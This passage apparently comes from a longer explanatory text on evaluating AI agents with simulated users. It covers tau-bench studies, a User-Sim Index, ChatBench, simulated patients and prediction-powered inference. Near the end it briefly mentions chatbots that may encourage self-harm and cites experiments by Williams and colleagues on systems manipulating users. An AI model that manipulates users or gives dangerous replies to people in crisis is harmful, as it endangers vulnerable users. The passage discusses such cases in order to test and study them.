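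A single simulated customer gives one success rate for everybody, so it can't show that an agent serves one group worse than another. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and location reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and location raised the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones. They blamed the agent alone in 49% of the simulated conversations and 24% of the human ones, and the customer alone in 40% and 62%, respectively. A developer who studied only simulated failures would therefore focus on the agent's mistakes in carrying out requests and miss many of the misunderstandings that real customers introduce.

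### *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* and its index

The second study tested more simulated users on more tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 retail and airline tasks, with three people per task. They had 31 models play the same customers. The agent, which was GPT-5.2 in every case, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

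In one example, the agent asked a customer for a name and postcode. The human customer typed only those and took eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o, simulating the customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three. The researchers call this an "easy mode" for the agent.

Their User-Sim Index averages six scores from 0 to 100:

index = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + 100 × (1 − MAE)] / 6

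D1 to D4 cover communication style, how customers give information, how they seek or express clarity, and how they react when things go wrong. Each is an average over several measured habits. If a habit has frequency M among simulated users and H among people, its score is:

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 100 × 2 × 1/30 ≈ 7. The ECE term again compares success rates at different levels of difficulty, but here a task's difficulty is based on its average success across all the simulating models, which is less noisy than five runs with a single model. MAE is the mean absolute error between simulated and human ratings of the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1.

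DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index. The scores for people come from comparing groups of participants with one another, so they show how much agreement is realistic:

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
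| Success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's success rates as closely as one group of people matched another, but it was among the worst at behaving like people. A researcher who needs accurate success rates might reasonably prefer it to DeepSeek-V3.1, so the separate scores are more useful than the index. The behaviour scores are also rough, because they compare averages, so a set of identical customers could score well, and because the measure of reactions to errors counts certain words whether or not the agent has made an error.

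People and automatic checks can disagree about whether a task succeeded. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check. They also rated the agent lower than GPT-5.1 did on human-likeness and on willingness to use it again.

The study may understate the gap in behaviour because it used an AI judge to remove human sessions with poor role-playing or careless survey answers, and real customers can be careless too. Both τ-bench studies are also limited because role-playing differs from actually wanting a refund.

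A more detailed prompt didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini was prompted to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. Its politeness moved closer to people's, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as they did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Each of the two studies paired people with only one agent. The studies therefore tested whether simulated users behave like people and produce the same success rates, but not whether agents rank in the same order with simulated users as with people.

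### Exam questions, patients and shoppers

In ChatBench, Chang and colleagues tested whether a simulated user could predict how often people would answer each question correctly with an AI's help. GPT-4o played the user. They also trained a version of it on real conversations about 237 questions, then tested both versions on other questions. The correlations with people's accuracy were:

| Method | People with GPT-4o | People with Llama |
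| --- | --- | --- |
| Free-text AI-alone test | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated user predicted people's results less accurately than a test of the AI alone. Chang and colleagues found that it rarely reproduced human mistakes and so greatly overestimated accuracy. Training improved its predictions, but for Llama the advantage over the AI-alone test is small enough that it could be due to chance.

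According to VentureBeat, the researchers in the Oxford medical trial also had a language model play the patients, told to use everyday language and no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with at most 34.5% for real participants using the same chatbots and 47.0% for the control group. A trial with simulated patients in the chatbot group would have suggested that chatbots improved diagnosis by about 14 points, when they actually made it worse.

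The simulated patients' advantage probably came partly from describing symptoms too well. *VeriSim* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI with less orderly patients, criticises earlier simulations for assuming that patients give an accurate and complete history as soon as the doctor asks.

Simulating a particular person is harder still. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), 40 people shopped with Amazon's Rufus assistant, and 40 "digital twins" then did the same tasks. Each twin was a language model given a description of one participant's background, habits and personality. Twins and people mostly agreed on whether to buy something, with an F1 score of 0.9, but only about 2% of pairs chose the same product.

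F1 combines the share of real purchases that the twins matched with the share of the twins' purchases that matched a real one. It can be high even without much predictive skill, since a twin that always bought would score 2 × 0.82/(1 + 0.82) ≈ 0.9 if 82% of people bought something. The 2% figure is also hard to interpret without a human comparison, because the same person might choose a different chair a week later.

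### Attempts to narrow the gap

A more capable model is not necessarily a better simulated user. In the τ-bench comparison by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) likewise found that much larger models were only slightly better than a small one at imitating specific users.

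Simulated users trained on real conversations have had better results. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulated user, and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a model that was only told to act like a user did no better than the original assistant, winning 50.6% of comparisons (plus or minus 4.2 points). The copy trained with a model that had learned from real users' messages won 58.1% (plus or minus 3.8). Each simulated user was used in only one training run, so some of this difference could be due to chance variation in training.

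Training a model to imitate people may not carry over to new tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested four models that others had trained this way, and all four scored below 68 on the index. The researchers think these models had trouble following complicated instructions about whom to play. ChatBench's simulated user did better after training on conversations from the same kind of task.

Other papers each make progress on one part of the problem. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that combining simulated users with different strengths brought the range of behaviour closer to that of real users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that its trained simulated users gave assistants ratings closer to those of real users than prompted simulated users did.

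*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026) directly tested how well simulated users rank systems. The study recreated 351 real sessions in which people worked with AI agents to make things such as web apps and games. It assessed six simulated users on how well they ranked the agents, how closely they resembled real users as a group, and how faithfully each one represented a particular user. None came first on all three, and the one that agreed best with the reference ranking was not the one that behaved most like real users. The same AI judge had labelled both real and simulated users' reactions for the rankings, so its mistakes could have inflated the agreement.

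They also tested whether methods of scoring simulated users can detect faults in them. They introduced ten faults, for instance by telling simulated users to approve broken work or favour one agent. Four existing sets of measures each detected between none and six of the faults, and all four missed the favouritism, although it distorted the ranking of agents. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had also designed the faults.

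One fault, ending conversations too early, improved some scores. The simulated users normally talked for too long, so cutting them short made them look more like real users as a group. A simulated user can therefore match people on average because two errors cancel out, and fixing only one of them would make the match worse.

### Correcting simulated results with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference, described earlier as a way to correct an AI grader, can also correct simulated users. It needs a large set of simulated results and a small set of cases with both a simulated result and a human one. The estimator is:

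estimate = Ȳ + λ × (F̄_N − F̄_n)

Here Ȳ is the average result for n people, F̄_n is the average simulated result for those same n cases, and F̄_N is the average simulated result for N further cases. The weight λ sets how much the simulated data count.

Suppose simulated users succeed in 70% of 10,000 cases. In a random sample of 100 cases, they succeed in 66% and people succeed in 50%. The sample seems slightly harder than average, so the human result needs a small upward correction. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 50 + 0.5 × (70 − 66) = 52%.

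The method doesn't assume that simulated users are accurate. If the human cases are a random sample from the same population as the simulated ones, F̄_N and F̄_n are equal on average, and so the correction is zero on average. A poor simulated user makes the method less useful but doesn't bias the estimate. With the best value of λ, the variance is:

(σ²/n) × [1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)]

Here σ² is the variance of the human results and ρ is the correlation between human and simulated results across cases. When N is much larger than n, the bracket becomes 1 − ρ², so n people provide as much information as n/(1 − ρ²) people without simulation. The table shows how many people without simulation would provide as much information as 100 people with ample simulated data. The last column is for λ = 1, with equal variance in the human and simulated results. Setting λ = 1 means adding the average human-minus-simulated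 difference to the average of the large simulated sample.

| Correlation | Worth with the best λ | Worth with λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 110 people | 71 people |
| 0.5 | 133 people | 100 people |
| 0.7 | 196 people | 167 people |
| 0.9 | 526 people | 500 people |

If the correlation is below 0.5, giving the simulated results full weight is worse than ignoring them. At a correlation of 0.9, unlimited simulated data makes a sample of 100 people as informative as one of 526, but 100 further simulated cases make it only as informative as one of about 168.

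Simulated users may not be able to correlate highly with the results of single conversations. In the earlier example of a right-or-wrong outcome, tasks accounted for 0.04 of the total variance of 0.25 and people for 0.02. A simulated user that predicted the difficulty of every task perfectly would have a correlation of √(0.04/0.25) = 0.4 with individual results, so 100 people would be as informative as about 119 without it. If it also predicted each person's ability perfectly, the correlation would rise to only about 0.49.

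The ChatBench correlations are higher because they compare averages for each question, so they apply when the question is the unit of analysis. If people have answered a random sample of 100 questions with GPT-4o's help, adding the trained simulated user's results on many more questions makes the sample about as informative as 166 questions answered by people. Adding results from the AI-alone test instead would make it about as informative as 132, at lower cost and without a simulated user.

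The method has several assumptions that are easy to break:

- The human cases must be a random sample of the population of interest, or a sample with known selection probabilities. Testing people only on the easiest tasks would bias the correction.
- The researcher must not train or adjust the simulated user on the people who provide the correction, because it would then look more accurate on their cases than on the rest. Splitting the human data and using each part to correct a model trained on the other avoids this.
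- The standard error must allow for people who do several tasks, and for the sampling of tasks, as in any other study.
- The human sample must be large enough to estimate λ and the variance reliably.

### Pairing cases, and moving to a new system

A researcher comparing people with simulated users has to pair the starting conditions, because a person and a simulated user can't have the same conversation in the way that a person and an AI grader can read the same essay. For each participant, the simulated user gets the same task, frozen version of the system and background information, which is collected before the session. The turn limit and scoring rule must also match.

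Giving the simulated user the first half of the participant's real conversation would raise the correlation, but the other 10,000 cases have no real conversation to start from. F̄_n and F̄_N would then measure different things, and their difference would no longer be zero on average. Researchers can validly reduce noise by averaging several simulated conversations per case, provided they do it the same way in both sets.

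A correction for one system may fail on another because the difference between real and simulated users depends on how the system responds. In the first table of this section, testing with simulated users who never leave out a detail overstates system A's rate by 90 − 66 = 24 points. Applying that correction to system B gives 80 − 24 = 56%, but B's rate with people is 75%. B would seem 10 points worse than A when it is 9 points better. The correction is too large because B asks for the details that people leave out, so their omissions lower its rate less.

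Each new system therefore needs its own human sample, even if only a small one. A developer with human data on several earlier systems could instead estimate how much the correction varies between systems. If the standard deviation is 8 points, a forecast for a new system has an uncertainty of at least 8 points, however many simulated conversations the developer runs.

The same problem arises with groups of people, so correcting a simulated result for one group requires participants from that group. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, correcting the simulated 50.0% to match US participants as a whole gives 45.2%, which is 5.8 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 5.4 points too low for speakers of Standard American English.

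Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour for ranking agents. Developers would use simulated users to compare many agents, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. If developers choose those tasks at random within each category, they can use the human data both to check the ranking and to correct the success rates.

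### Piloting and dangerous scenarios

Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, argue that a simulated user doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. They compare simulation to testing search engines with incomplete lists of relevant documents. Missing documents affect the scores but tend not to change which search engine does better. The analogy works when the errors affect all systems about equally, as they do for the forgetful simulated users in the first table, but not when one system depends more than another on what the simulated user leaves out.

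Control is a stronger argument for simulated users. A researcher can make a simulated user steadily less patient and see when a system starts to fail, which is difficult with people, who differ in many ways at once. Researchers can also use simulated users to test a version that is too unreliable to show to customers.

Piloting is a good use because the researcher will check the results with people anyway. A few hundred simulated sessions can reveal a task with no correct answer, a broken button or a scoring rule that rejects good answers. They are less reliable for deciding how many people to recruit. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, reran 12 classic experiments with simulated participants and scored two kinds of agreement: whether the data supported the same conclusion about an effect, and whether the effect was the same size. The first score uses the probability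 of a real effect given the data from people, πₕ, and from simulated participants, πₐ:

agreement = πₕπₐ + (1 − πₕ)(1 − πₐ)

If the human data make an effect 95% likely and the simulated data make it 20% likely, agreement, the chance that both show the effect or both don't, is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.23. Across ten models and four ways of prompting them, agreement with people was limited and inconsistent, and larger models weren't reliably better. There is a similar doubt about using AI judges in place of people in debate, since weaker AI judges didn't correct their mistakes as people did in the experiments by Carro and colleagues.

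If a researcher plans a study using simulated participants who show an effect twice as large as the real one, the study will recruit only about a quarter of the people it needs. Simulated participants can exaggerate an effect just by being too alike, because halving the spread of scores doubles the effect measured in standard deviations.

Simulated users are hardest to replace in dangerous scenarios. Nobody should ask a person in crisis to test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, but a simulated user can describe the same crisis to hundreds of versions of the chatbot. The experiments on targeted manipulation by Williams and colleagues, for example, needed users whom the system could harm. If the system gives a dangerous reply to a message that a real person could plausibly send, the developer has found a real fault, even if the message was simulated.

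The absence of dangerous replies is much weaker evidence. After 10,000 independent simulated conversations without one, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.03% with those simulated users. The rate could be much higher with real people who hint at a crisis instead of describing it, or mention it only after an hour of talking about something else.
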